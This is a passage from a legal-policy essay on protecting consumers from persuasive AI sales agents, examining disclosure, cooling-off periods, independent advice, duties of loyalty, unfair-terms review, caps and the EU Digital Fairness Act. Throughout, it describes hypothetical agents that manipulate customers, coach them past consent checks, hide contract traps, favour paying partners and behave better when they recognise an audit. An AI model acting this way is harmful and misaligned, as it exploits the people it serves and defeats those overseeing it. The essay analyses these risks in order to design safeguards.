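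Conversation can help too. A 2020 review of medical consent by Johanna Glaser and colleagues found that interactive methods seemed to work best, especially when patients had to answer questions or explain the procedure back to the doctor. But a seller's AI agent could get around these checks by coaching people to give the right answers.

Regulators cannot assume that a sensible warning will work. *Unintended Consequences*, a study of legally required warnings about mail-in rebates, notes that earlier research had found some warnings effective and others useless, while a few increased the behaviour they were supposed to prevent. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* suggests that firms survey customers about what they expect a contract to say, then warn them only about terms worse than they expected, starting with the most important. Ms A's warning might be a single sentence: "If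 you sell after ten years, this will probably have cost you as much as a loan at 15% a year."

A much more capable agent could show her that sentence and still persuade her that it doesn't matter. It might truthfully say that a loan would mean monthly payments, then turn to how much she has been looking forward to a new kitchen. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study and Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, customers who knew about the seller's interest were influenced almost as much as those who did not. It would therefore help if a regulator wrote the warning and customers saw it on a separate page before the agent could comment.

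The agent could also help design a product with costs that the required figure leaves out. For example, the firm could take a smaller share of the house but charge a large penalty if Ms A rents out a room. Regulators can add penalties to the form, but the agent would always be able to design new products faster than they could update it. Disclosure is likely to work best for standard products with one price that people can compare.

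### The right to change one's mind

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after an agreement during which a person may withdraw without giving a reason. It gives people time to recover from sales pressure and learn what they did not know when they agreed. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) describes its aim as protecting consumers from sellers with superior skill and knowledge, so it addresses a kind of capability gap.

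EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract they made online, by phone or at home. If the trader fails to tell them about this right, it lasts up to a year longer. Since June 2026, online traders have had to provide a withdrawal button. But the rules exclude contracts that transfer rights in land, so they probably would not cover the sale of a share in a house.

American law is narrower. A federal rule gives people three business days to cancel certain sales. According to FindLaw, these include door-to-door sales over $25. The rule does not cover sales made entirely online, where most people will encounter AI agents. Another federal law gives borrowers three business days to cancel many loans secured on their existing home. Firms that buy a share of a home's future value often say that they are not lending, so Ms A might have to argue that her deal is a loan before she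 could cancel it.

For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to let customers cancel within a set period, and they reported that few customers did. Customers were more likely to cancel if they were told about the right orally as well as in writing. The businesses may have had reasons to play down cancellations, but Sovern still doubted that cancellation rights did much good. He told Marketplace (2024) that the rights may be useless, or that few customers may use them because sellers offer better deals when they know customers can back out. He added that the rights cost businesses very little.

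People do withdraw when they can see what is wrong. Customers return roughly half of the clothing parcels that German online shops send out, because they can easily tell when a shirt doesn't fit. A bad financial contract may look fine for years. Ms A would learn nothing new about her deal in 14 days unless she went looking.

The persuasion may also outlast the cooling-off period. In their 2025 study of political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the AI's effect remained after a month. If 40% remains after 30 days and the effect fades by the same proportion each day, the share left after *t* days is 0.4^(t/30), which gives 91% after three days and 65% after fourteen. These figures are rough, because persuasion often fades fastest at first and the study measured political opinions rather than decisions about contracts. But they suggest that a three-day cooling-off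 period would often expire while the customer was still convinced.

The seller's agent could also use the cooling-off period to its advantage. It might first make the purchase seem safe ("You can always cancel"), then check in every evening to answer doubts. Some companion apps already respond to a goodbye by appealing to the user's guilt or curiosity, and a sales agent could respond to a cancellation the same way. A cooling-off period would protect people better if the agent had to stay silent unless the customer contacted it.

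### Waiting before signing

A compulsory wait before agreement protects customers who do nothing, whereas a right to withdraw leaves them bound. French borrowers cannot accept a mortgage offer until ten days after they receive it, and the lender must keep the offer open for at least thirty days. A borrower who loses interest, or whose daughter talks her out of the loan, can let the offer lapse. The rule also prevents lenders from rushing borrowers with an offer that expires at midnight.

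A wait like this seems well suited to AI agents, because it does not require the customer to notice that anything is wrong. It also makes skilled persuasion less effective, since the customer's decision has to last ten days without the agent. Slowing the conversation may help too, since limiting the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of a human debater's removed its lead over coached debaters.

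Legislators could limit compulsory waits to deals that put a home, a pension or several months' income at risk. A ten-day wait would be unreasonable for a train ticket or a hotel room in a storm. Even for large sums, delay can hurt someone who needs the money for an urgent operation, so legislators could also let people shorten the wait in an emergency after speaking to someone outside the firm.

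Extra time helps only people who can use it to understand what they are agreeing to. Ms A could ask her daughter, compare prices and work out what she is giving up. The homeowner could read her 4,000-clause mortgage every night for a year and still not know what she would owe, so she needs help from someone else.

### The Etridge procedure

Independent advice comes from someone who owes duties to the weaker party alone and has no stake in the deal. It can repair a lack of understanding and sometimes weaken another person's influence. The most detailed legal procedure for it comes from *Etridge*, in which wives had mortgaged their homes for their husbands' debts. For later cases, the House of Lords set out what a lender should do if it wants to rely on a solicitor's advice:

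1. The lender writes directly to the wife. It explains that a solicitor acting for her must confirm that she has received advice, and that afterwards she should not be able to dispute that the documents bind her.
2. She names a solicitor. The lender waits for her own reply before it goes ahead.
3. The lender sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the husband's current debts and the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan. If the husband refuses to let it share them, the deal cannot proceed. If the lender suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it must tell the solicitor why.
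4. The solicitor meets her face to face, without her husband. He explains in plain language what the documents do, how serious the risks are (she could lose her home or go bankrupt) and that she is free to refuse.
5. He asks whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate, for example for a limit on what she could owe.
6. Only with her permission does he confirm to the lender that he has explained all this. If the lender has withheld information he asked for, he should refuse.

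If a wife grants a mortgage to secure her husband's debts and the lender takes no reasonable steps to explain the risks to her, the law treats the lender as knowing about any undue influence or misrepresentation by the husband, so she may be able to escape the mortgage. The lender's duty applies whenever the relationship between the borrower and the person providing security is not commercial. Lord Nicholls wanted a simple trigger because a bank cannot be expected to measure how much a daughter trusts her father. A similar rule for AI agents could apply whenever an agent that has been advising someone offers that person a large transaction, without requiring proof of how much the person trusted it.

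The judges acknowledged that the procedure has limits. A solicitor who thinks the deal is bad should say so and give reasons, but the wife may still sign. He should refuse to act further only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her. Lord Bingham thought the procedure would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

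The solicitor may also act for the husband. Lord Nicholls recognised that such a solicitor might put the wife's interests second, perhaps without realising it. But a separate solicitor costs more, and some wives would rather talk to a solicitor they know. He thought it was enough that any solicitor who advises her owes her professional duties and must withdraw if a real conflict arises.

The greatest weakness was the quality of the advice. The wives' lawyers called the existing system a charade, and Lord Nicholls said the most disturbing feature of some of the cases was how perfunctory the advice had been. He responded by listing what a solicitor must cover. But if the solicitor does the job badly, the wife has to sue the solicitor, because the lender can usually still enforce the mortgage unless it knew or should have realised that something was wrong.

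Similar problems have affected advice about reverse mortgages, which let older Americans borrow against their homes. Before taking out a federally insured one, borrowers must see an approved counsellor. In 2009 US government investigators posed as customers in 15 counselling sessions. The counsellors generally gave accurate information, but none covered every required topic.

Outside review can still change what firms sell. In 2006 Illinois required some borrowers in parts of Chicago to see a housing counsellor if they or their loans were risky. The counsellor reported to the state regulator. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that the programme cut mortgage activity there by about half, largely because lenders that specialised in risky loans left. This supports Sovern's more hopeful explanation, that a safeguard few people seem to use may still affect what sellers offer. But the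 programme also made credit harder to get.

Even excellent advice cannot fix every flaw in a person's consent. In *Heller*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that independent advice matters only to the extent that it reduces the inequality between the parties. For example, a desperate person may understand a contract better after a lawyer explains it but still be just as desperate.

### Three advisers for Ms A

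*Etridge* was mainly about lenders who benefited from someone else's influence. Ms A's finance firm would rely on advice to show that she was free of its own agent's influence, so applying the procedure to her case is an inference.

Suppose first that she sees a human solicitor. The firm sends him the terms and, if it has one, its forecast of how long she will stay in the house. He works out the yearly cost, asks two competitors what they would pay, and meets her without the agent on her phone. He learns that she wants her daughter to inherit and that a competitor would pay $70,000 for the same share. His advice might cost her a few hundred dollars, little compared with what she could lose. This safeguard still works when the agent is much more capable, because the deal itself is simple. But the solicitor should work from the documents and put his questions to the firm in writing, because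 the agent may persuade him too if he lets it talk him through the deal.

Now suppose that the firm offers her a second AI agent, which it calls her personal adviser. *Etridge* quotes an older judgment that requires advice from someone free of any interest that could affect the decision, and "removed entirely from the suspected atmosphere". The firm's second agent fails both requirements, however fair it sounds. A solicitor who also acts for the husband can be acceptable because he owes the wife duties, and she can sue him. Nothing comparable binds the firm's agent. (Since June 2026, EU customers buying financial services online have been able to ask for a human if the firm uses a chatbot to explain them. That human can clear up a misunderstanding but still works for the seller.)

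An AI agent from a rival finance firm also has an interest, because it wants her business, so it would not count as independent. But it would have good reason to point out that the first firm is underpaying her. Akbir Khan and colleagues found some support for using rivals like this in 2024. They had people answer questions about stories they could not read, while two AI models that had read them argued for different answers. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote from the stories, and software showed which quotations were genuine. However, each question had a correct answer, and one model always argued for it. Two finance firms could both argue well for bad deals, and neither would gain by telling Ms A that she doesn't need to sell.

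### What "independent" and "competent" would need to mean

An AI adviser could be biased in ways that nobody would think to check for in a human. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, lists several of them. A third party could pay for the adviser's hidden instructions, the documents it consults or the data its developer trained it on. It could also pay to have something left out, such as any mention of a competitor. The bill would require operators to keep a register of such arrangements and let users ask whether one affected an answer. Disclosure is too weak a test of independence. An adviser on a large deal should have no such arrangements related to the deal, and an outside auditor should be able to verify this.

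An adviser with no financial ties to the seller can still make the same mistakes as the seller's agent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the seller's agent has overlooked a danger in the 4,000-clause mortgage, a second model might overlook it too, and the homeowner would take the second opinion as confirmation. Worse, a seller that knew which dangers a popular adviser tends to miss could write them into a contract.

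Competence is easier to test. An independent laboratory could give the adviser several hundred contracts, hide a harmful term in half of them, and count the terms it misses and its false alarms. A highly capable AI that is trying to fool the adviser should write some of the contracts, since an adviser that catches careless drafting may miss a deliberate trap. The laboratory should also check that the adviser says so when it cannot work out what a contract does.

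Even an adviser that passed every test might not free Ms A from influence. If she does whatever the first agent suggests, she may come to do the same with the second, and still not decide for herself. The fourth step of the *Etridge* procedure therefore matters as much for an AI adviser as for a solicitor. The AI adviser would have to explain her options, tell her that she can refuse and find out what she wants before recommending anything.

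### Is a deal easier to check than to design?

If checking a contract took much less ability than writing one, an adviser of modest ability could protect people from a brilliant seller. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is the answer.

A simple program can check some claims about a contract, even when a far more capable agent makes them. Suppose a mortgage lender promises that the payment will never exceed $1,500 a month. If the lender writes the terms precisely enough, its agent could supply a mathematical proof that the promise holds, and the program could check every step. Someone would still have to check that the precise version matches the contract the homeowner signs.

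Searching for unknown traps is much harder, because the checker has to rule out every harmful combination of clauses and the designer needs only one. With 4,000 clauses there are nearly 8 million pairs, and a trap might depend on five clauses and a fall in house prices. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that a bank that bundles loans into complex financial products can concentrate the bad loans in a few of them, in a pattern that buyers have no practical way to detect, even with a powerful checker. Their result assumes that finding certain dense clusters in a large network is as hard as computer scientists believe. If it is, a more capable adviser would not necessarily help, because a trap that is easy to hide may be impractical for any adviser to find.

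So an adviser should not have to prove that a trap exists before warning against a deal. In the *Etridge* procedure, a solicitor who lacks the information he needs refuses to give the lender his confirmation, and the lender proceeds at its own risk. An AI adviser could also withhold confirmation when it cannot establish the most the homeowner could lose. The seller would then have to simplify the contract or prove its promises to get the confirmation. The homeowner could still sign despite the warning, because under *Etridge* the final decision is hers.

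## Safeguards that do not depend on the person's judgement: loyalty, fair terms and outside approval

If the homeowner signs the 4,000-clause mortgage despite her adviser's warning, safeguards that help people decide can do nothing more for her. Because her consent may not mean much, the law can also control the lender or the deal. For example, a court can refuse to enforce unfair terms, and legislators can limit how much the lender may take from her. When such rules work, they protect her even if she never suspects that anything is wrong.

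### The "grand bargain" over fine print

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarise US case law. They don't bind courts, but judges often follow them. In 2012 the institute recruited law professors to write a Restatement of consumer contract law. They included Ben-Shahar, the critic of mandatory disclosure, and Marotta-Wurgler, who had helped measure how few shoppers open a licence agreement.

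Berman's *A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement of the Law* describes the "grand bargain" in the Restatement's drafts. A business could add standard terms to a contract just by giving customers reasonable notice of them and a chance to read them. In return, judges would look harder at whether the terms were fair. This makes sense if nobody reads fine print, because stricter consent rules would only give customers more boxes to tick.

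Consumer groups and officials from 24 states objected to the proposed Restatement. Public Citizen's *ALI's Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts* predicted that judges would enforce fine print without real agreement but would not strike down unfair terms, because most of them dislike interfering with contracts. Berman thought that customers had already stopped really agreeing to fine print, but that having courts review the terms afterwards was a poor substitute, since few customers get to court. He preferred state laws that list forbidden terms, with a way to update the list.

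At a contentious meeting in 2019, the Institute's members approved only the definitions. In *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, McCoy (2025), who advised on the project, recounts the compromise they approved in 2022, which kept the easy rule for adding terms. But under the final text, published in 2024, judges are to prefer the reading of a standard term that goes against the business, and to respect what consumers reasonably expect. They can also consider how complex a term is and whether the business used pressure or manipulation. McCoy still finds consumer contracts "easy to enter and hard to break", partly because so many send disputes to private arbitration, where no judge will apply these protections.

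According to *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, 2025), the Restatement presumes that standard terms meet the first half of the American test for unconscionability, which requires a defect in how the customer came to agree. This would help a customer dealing with a very capable AI agent, because she would not have to prove what she had failed to understand.

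The presumption is weaker for terms that customers notice and care about. Bar-Gill and colleagues give the example of a gym that charges less per month if members accept a penalty for leaving early. Members generally understand the trade-off, some of them want it, and competition between gyms should keep it reasonable. The drafters' notes apply the same reasoning to prices, and say that courts should normally leave even "egregiously high" ones alone. (McCoy points out that the notes are not part of the official text.)

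Competition may not discipline AI agents in this way if they quote each customer a different price, as the bicycle shop's agent does. Ms A saw her price clearly and still could not tell that it was bad. The Restatement's section on deception might help her more. Bar-Gill and colleagues explain that a business misleads customers if it emphasises some parts of the price in a way that "obscures the total cost". An agent that kept mentioning the lack of monthly payments but never mentioned a cost of about 15% a year might be doing this.

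### Why a clear but terrible price survives in Europe

European courts have had a similar power for three decades. Under *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment, and an annex lists examples. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) applies this rule to terms that AI writes. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that national judges must raise a term's unfairness themselves if they have the necessary facts, so a consumer who is already in court can win on a point she never noticed.

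However, judges cannot assess the main subject matter of the contract or whether the price is adequate if the terms are in plain, intelligible language. A recital to the directive (available on EUR-Lex) gives insurance as an example. An insurer calculates the premium from the risks it covers, so if a policy states those risks clearly, a court should not add to them.

This leaves a large gap. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court held that banks' charges for unauthorised overdrafts were part of the price of a current account, so the regulator could not challenge them as too high for what customers got. A court applying the directive to Ms A's deal could strike out a hidden penalty for renting out a room, but it could not reject "30% of your house for $40,000" as a bad price, because that term is the price and is in plain language. A firm whose AI agent can persuade people to accept a bad price therefore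 does not need to hide anything in the fine print.

The directive is stricter with a contract nobody can follow, such as the 4,000-clause mortgage, than with a simple one that is a terrible deal. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about Hungarian mortgages linked to the Swiss franc, the Court of Justice held that terms are plain and intelligible only if consumers can evaluate their economic consequences. The homeowner cannot evaluate the consequences of hers, so a court could probably review even the terms that set her interest.

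An AI agent might also help a firm escape the directive altogether, because the directive covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. If the agent haggled with each customer over each clause, the firm could argue that every term had been individually negotiated, even though the customer had won no concessions. No court has ruled on this argument. It is not available under UK law, which dropped the exception for negotiated terms in 2015.

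The directive also lets countries authorise judges to review even a plainly worded price, according to Lexploria's summary of a Court of Justice ruling. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has gone further, requiring financial firms since 2023 to ensure that what retail customers pay is reasonable for what they get. If that rule covered Ms A's firm, the firm would have to justify her price before selling her anything.

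### What a duty of loyalty would add

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally in another person's interests and to avoid conflicts of interest. Trustees, lawyers and company directors owe this duty, and may not profit from their position unless the person they serve gives informed consent. Courts enforce this rule very strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ended, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hand it over, along with the profits, even though the child could never have got it.

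This strictness would help people dealing with AI agents. Someone who claims undue influence may have to reconstruct how the other side gained her agreement, but if the other side owes her loyalty, she mainly has to show that it had a conflict of interest. If Ms A's firm were her fiduciary, it would have to prove that it had told her everything relevant and treated her fairly, and she would not need to find the manipulative message in three weeks of chat.

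It is unclear whether the firm is her fiduciary. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers owed them no fiduciary duty, because the dealers were seeking their own profit from the sale. One customer, Mr Johnson, won under a consumer credit statute instead, partly because the lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 55% of the loan's total cost. An AI agent that sells home finance resembles a car dealer, though one that has managed someone's bills for three weeks looks more like an adviser. No court has decided whether that is enough to create a fiduciary duty.

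In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies such as Google and Facebook owe their users a duty of loyalty. He called them *information fiduciaries*, because people have to trust them with personal data and cannot see what they do with it. He thought they should not use the data to betray their users, but that they would owe users less than a doctor owes patients and could still sell advertising.

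Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea of a duty of loyalty to users in 2019. A company funded by advertising earns more when users spend longer online and reveal more about themselves, and its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen concluded that a duty of loyalty would either conflict with the business model or be too weak to change it, and might distract legislators from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model itself. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a statute could require them to put users first. That seems right as a matter of law, but a company would still have an incentive to comply as cheaply as possible.

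In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed something close to a loyalty rule for AI in finance. Brokers and investment advisers who used predictive technology with investors would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest that put the firm ahead of investors. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The industry called the proposal far too broad, and the Commission withdrew it in June 2025. Marks's proposal, which would hold companies responsible for the trust their AI assistants cultivate, would reach well beyond finance.

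### Can an agent serve both its provider and its user?

An agent's loyalty to its user depends mostly on how the provider makes money. If a user pays $10 a month for a shopping agent and nobody else pays, the provider does best when she is satisfied. If an airline also pays the provider a commission, the provider has a reason to make the agent favour that airline, even when another would suit her better.

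Fiduciary law lets a client accept a conflict of interest after full disclosure. That works when the client is a company with its own lawyers. But an ordinary user would have to judge how far the conflict affects advice she cannot evaluate, and the agent could be the one asking for her consent. A duty of loyalty for AI agents would therefore work better if users could not waive it.

A simpler approach is to ban the payments. The UK stopped investment advisers from taking commission from product providers at the end of 2012. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, but many people with modest savings were unwilling to pay a fee for advice. An AI agent costs much less to run than a human adviser, so a similar ban for AI agents might leave fewer people without advice.

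Disloyalty may also be easier to detect in an AI agent than in a person. An auditor could give an agent the same 10,000 requests twice, once with a commission attached to one airline and once without. If the agent recommends that airline 30% of the time without the commission and 45% of the time with it, the commission is affecting its advice. The auditor does not have to know which flight is best, so the test should still work when agents are far better than people at choosing. But it would miss a preference for the provider's own products if the agent had acquired it in training and nobody could switch it off for comparison. A capable agent might also recognise the test and behave better during it.

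### Asking a judge first

In England, the settlement of a child's legal claim binds the child only if a judge approves it. The judge usually reads a confidential opinion from the child's lawyer about what the claim is worth, and asks whether the settlement is in the child's interests. The same rule covers adults who lack the capacity to conduct their own case.

*Dunhill v Burgin* (2014) shows how much a requirement for outside approval can protect someone. Joanne Dunhill suffered a serious head injury when a motorcycle hit her in 1999. She settled her claim just before the trial for £12,500, without a judge's approval, because nobody realised that she lacked capacity. Her lawyers later valued the claim at more than £2 million, and even the other side's figure was about £800,000. The UK Supreme Court held that the settlement was invalid, even though the other side had not known that she lacked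 capacity. Under the ordinary contract rule in *Hart v O'Connor*, the settlement would have bound her because they did not know.

Outside approval works much less well when nobody argues against the deal. Americans who win injury claims often receive the money in instalments over decades, and companies offer to buy the future payments for cash. State laws generally require a judge to find that such a sale is in the seller's best interest. In 2015 the *Washington Post* described a Baltimore woman, poisoned by lead paint as a child, who had sold payments then worth about $338,000 for less than $63,000 with a judge's approval. The following year a federal regulator sued the company that bought her payments, alleging that the supposedly independent lawyer who advised sellers gave them almost no advice and took his fees from the company.

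Her deal was much like Ms A's, and the judge missed the problem even though there was no AI agent on the other side. Both parties wanted his approval, so he heard only the case for it. A very capable agent could also prepare flawless paperwork and coach the customer on how to answer the judge's questions. Approval would be a stronger safeguard if someone had the job of opposing the deal, and if the judge had to refuse whenever the firm could not establish the most the customer could lose.

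Reviewing individual deals is also expensive. If a hearing costs $1,000, it would never be worth holding for a $98 bicycle, but it could be for a deal like Ms A's. If 16% would be a fair share, her 30% deal costs her about $75,000 when she sells after ten years, or about $35,000 in today's money at 8% interest. Hearings would then pay for themselves if one in every 35 stopped such a deal.

An alternative is to approve a product once, as regulators do with medicines. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed in 2013 that a US agency should examine new financial products before anyone could sell them. A $500,000 review of a home-finance contract would cost $10 per customer if 50,000 people used the contract. But a single approval requires everyone to get the same contract, so an agent could not tailor terms to each customer. An approver can also have interests of its own, as the US government did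 when it approved sales of tribal land and was also the buyer.

### Caps, exits and bans

A cap limits how much a person can lose, however badly she decides. Suppose a law let Ms A's firm take either 30% of the sale price or its $40,000 plus 12% a year, whichever was less. If the house's value grows by 3% a year, the cap would make a large difference to an early sale and none to a late one:

| Sale after | Firm receives without the cap | Firm receives with the cap |
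|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $139,100 | $70,500 |
| 10 years | $161,300 | $124,200 |
| 20 years | $216,700 | $216,700 |

The agent's persuasive skill does not affect these figures, and Ms A's daughter could check them with a calculator. The cap would also give the firm much less reason to look for customers who will move soon.

Legislators can limit the length of a contract as well as the money involved. California does not enforce a contract for personal services against the worker for more than seven years. In 1944 the actress Olivia de Havilland used this rule to leave Warner Bros, without anyone having to decide whether she had understood her contract when she signed it. The studio had tried to extend the contract by the months it had suspended her.

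A right to exit lasts longer than a cooling-off period. Since 2022, German consumers whose subscriptions renew automatically have been able to cancel with a month's notice after the first term. EU borrowers can repay a mortgage early, although the lender may be able to charge them for its losses. Such rights are useful when the effect of persuasion fades over several months, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But the person still has to realise that she wants to leave, and a firm can make leaving expensive. If Ms A could buy back the firm's share only at its current value, she would gain almost nothing from the right.

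Other agreements, such as those to sell a vote or become a slave, are void whatever the parties want. A more modest ban could stop an agent that manages someone's household bills from also selling her anything that puts her home at risk. This ban would have prevented Ms A's deal in the chat, but she could still have sold a share of her house to another firm.

A capable agent would look for ways around all these rules. A cap on loans gives firms a reason to call a loan something else, and a limit of $5,000 per contract offers little protection if the agent can sell someone ten contracts. Legislators could cap the total instead, but somebody would then have to record everything a person agrees to. Broad rules about the effect of a deal are harder to avoid than narrow ones about its form, though they leave more for a judge to decide.

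### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force, and the Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements.

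The Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and existing law gives consumers remedies for such practices, which can include ending the contract. This would be more useful to someone in Ms A's position than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which does not state what happens to the contract. The new limit on personalised prices is much narrower, because it would apply only if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a child or vulnerable, and if harm was reasonably likely. It probably would not help the woman who paid $98 for a bicycle.

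Two articles cover software that makes contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that users would have to choose one of three settings when they first used an agent:

- They approve every contract.
- They approve only certain kinds, by criteria such as a maximum price.
- They approve nothing, and the agent makes contracts by itself.

The Act would also impose a duty of information meant to stop such agents from becoming "double agents", but this duty requires disclosure rather than loyalty. A maximum price is a real limit, but the user has to choose it sensibly, and people who pick the third setting give up the protection. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly argues that the Act as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital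 Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the Act will protect people well where AI agents are involved.

In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) had suggested the bolder step of stating in law that a trader who exploits "digital asymmetry" breaches its duty of professional diligence. Such a rule would come close to regulating the capability gap itself, although courts would have to decide when a firm is exploiting the gap and when it is merely benefiting from it.

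UK regulators have so far relied on existing law. KPMG's *Agentic AI in retail* notes that both the CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, have issued guidance. Holding a firm responsible for its agent still falls well short of limiting what the agent may sell.

### Protecting people from deals they want

The main objection to these rules is that they are paternalistic. Some gym members want the cheap rate with the exit penalty. Some homeowners need $40,000 this month, have no other way to get it, and expect to move within five years. If the law capped the firm's return at 12%, the firm might turn these homeowners away, and they would be worse off by their own judgement.

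The objection applies to some safeguards more than others. A duty of loyalty restricts the adviser and leaves the client free to do what she likes. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that even refusing to enforce an unconscionable contract need not be paternalistic, because a court can decline to help one person exploit another without claiming to know what is good for the victim. Her argument explains a judge's motives well, but it does not help a customer whom firms then refuse to serve.

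Caps and bans need a different defence. People sometimes choose to limit their own future choices, for example by asking a casino to bar them. Voters who know that an AI agent might talk any of them into a bad deal could reasonably support a limit on such deals before any agent approaches them. But voters who would never want the deal would also be limiting those who do. The dispute over loot boxes, which are video-game purchases with unknown contents, shows how hard it is to decide how far a ban should go. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal would ban loot boxes aimed at minors. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a ban on all paid loot boxes.

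If people can opt out of a protection, a persuasive seller can talk them into doing so. Since 2010 US banks have needed a customer's permission before charging overdraft fees on everyday debit card payments. The law professor Lauren Willis found in 2013 that banks had marketed the fees hard, and that many of the customers who overdrew most often had given permission. If a bank's leaflets and staff could persuade these customers, a much more capable agent could probably persuade nearly anyone. It would be safer to let people exceed a cap only after someone outside the firm had approved the deal.

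The approver may be outmatched by the agent or captured by the firm. A fixed cap is less exposed to this, because no agent can negotiate it away during a sale. But legislators have to set the cap and decide when to change it, and firms can use AI to lobby them too. Kolt's worry that AI agents will help write the law also applies here. Still, outsiders can monitor a cap more easily, since a proposal to raise it from 12% to 20% is much easier to understand than 4,000 clauses.

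### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Defect addressed | Must the person judge the deal? | Evidence | Main weakness as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the AI and whom it serves | False beliefs about the other side | Yes | Disclosing the seller's interest barely changed choices in two experiments | Persuasion works on people who know about it |
| Tested cost warnings | Missing information | Yes | Better mortgage forms raised correct answers from 61% to 80% | The agent can explain the warning away or move the cost elsewhere |
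| Cooling-off period | Haste and pressure | Yes | Businesses reported few cancellations | The person may still be convinced when it ends |
| Compulsory wait | Haste and pressure | Yes, but doing nothing keeps her safe | No direct test with AI agents | Time does not help with terms nobody can follow |
| Independent advice | Ignorance and influence | Partly | Counselling in Illinois drove out risky lenders, but advice is often poor | The adviser may miss a trap or be persuaded too |
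| The person's own AI agent | Unequal skill | Partly, by choosing the agent and its limits | Stronger models got better prices in Project Deal | The other side may have a better agent, and the owner may not notice |
| Cancelling for undue influence | Abused trust | No, but she must realise and sue | Long use between humans, none yet with AI | The influence may be brief or impossible to see |
| Holding the firm to its summary | Unreadable terms | Only the summary | *Curtis*, and a similar US rule on clear promises | It works only for promises that events can test |
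| Review of unfair terms | One-sided terms | No, but a case must reach court | Long use in Europe; arbitration blocks many US claims | A clear but bad price often survives |
| Duty of loyalty | Conflicts of interest | No, if she cannot waive it | The UK's commission ban reduced biased sales | Subtle disloyalty is hard to detect |
| Outside approval | Any defect the approver can see | No | It saved Dunhill's claim but failed the Baltimore woman | The approver may be outmatched or captured |
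| Caps | Large losses | No | Rate caps bind, but reduce lending to risky borrowers | The agent looks for a cost or product outside the cap |
| Exit rights | Being trapped | Yes, but later | Persuasion faded within months in experiments | She may not notice the harm, or leaving may cost too much |
| Bans | Deals or methods too harmful to allow | No | No announced enforcement of the EU's manipulation ban in its first year | New methods may fall outside the wording |
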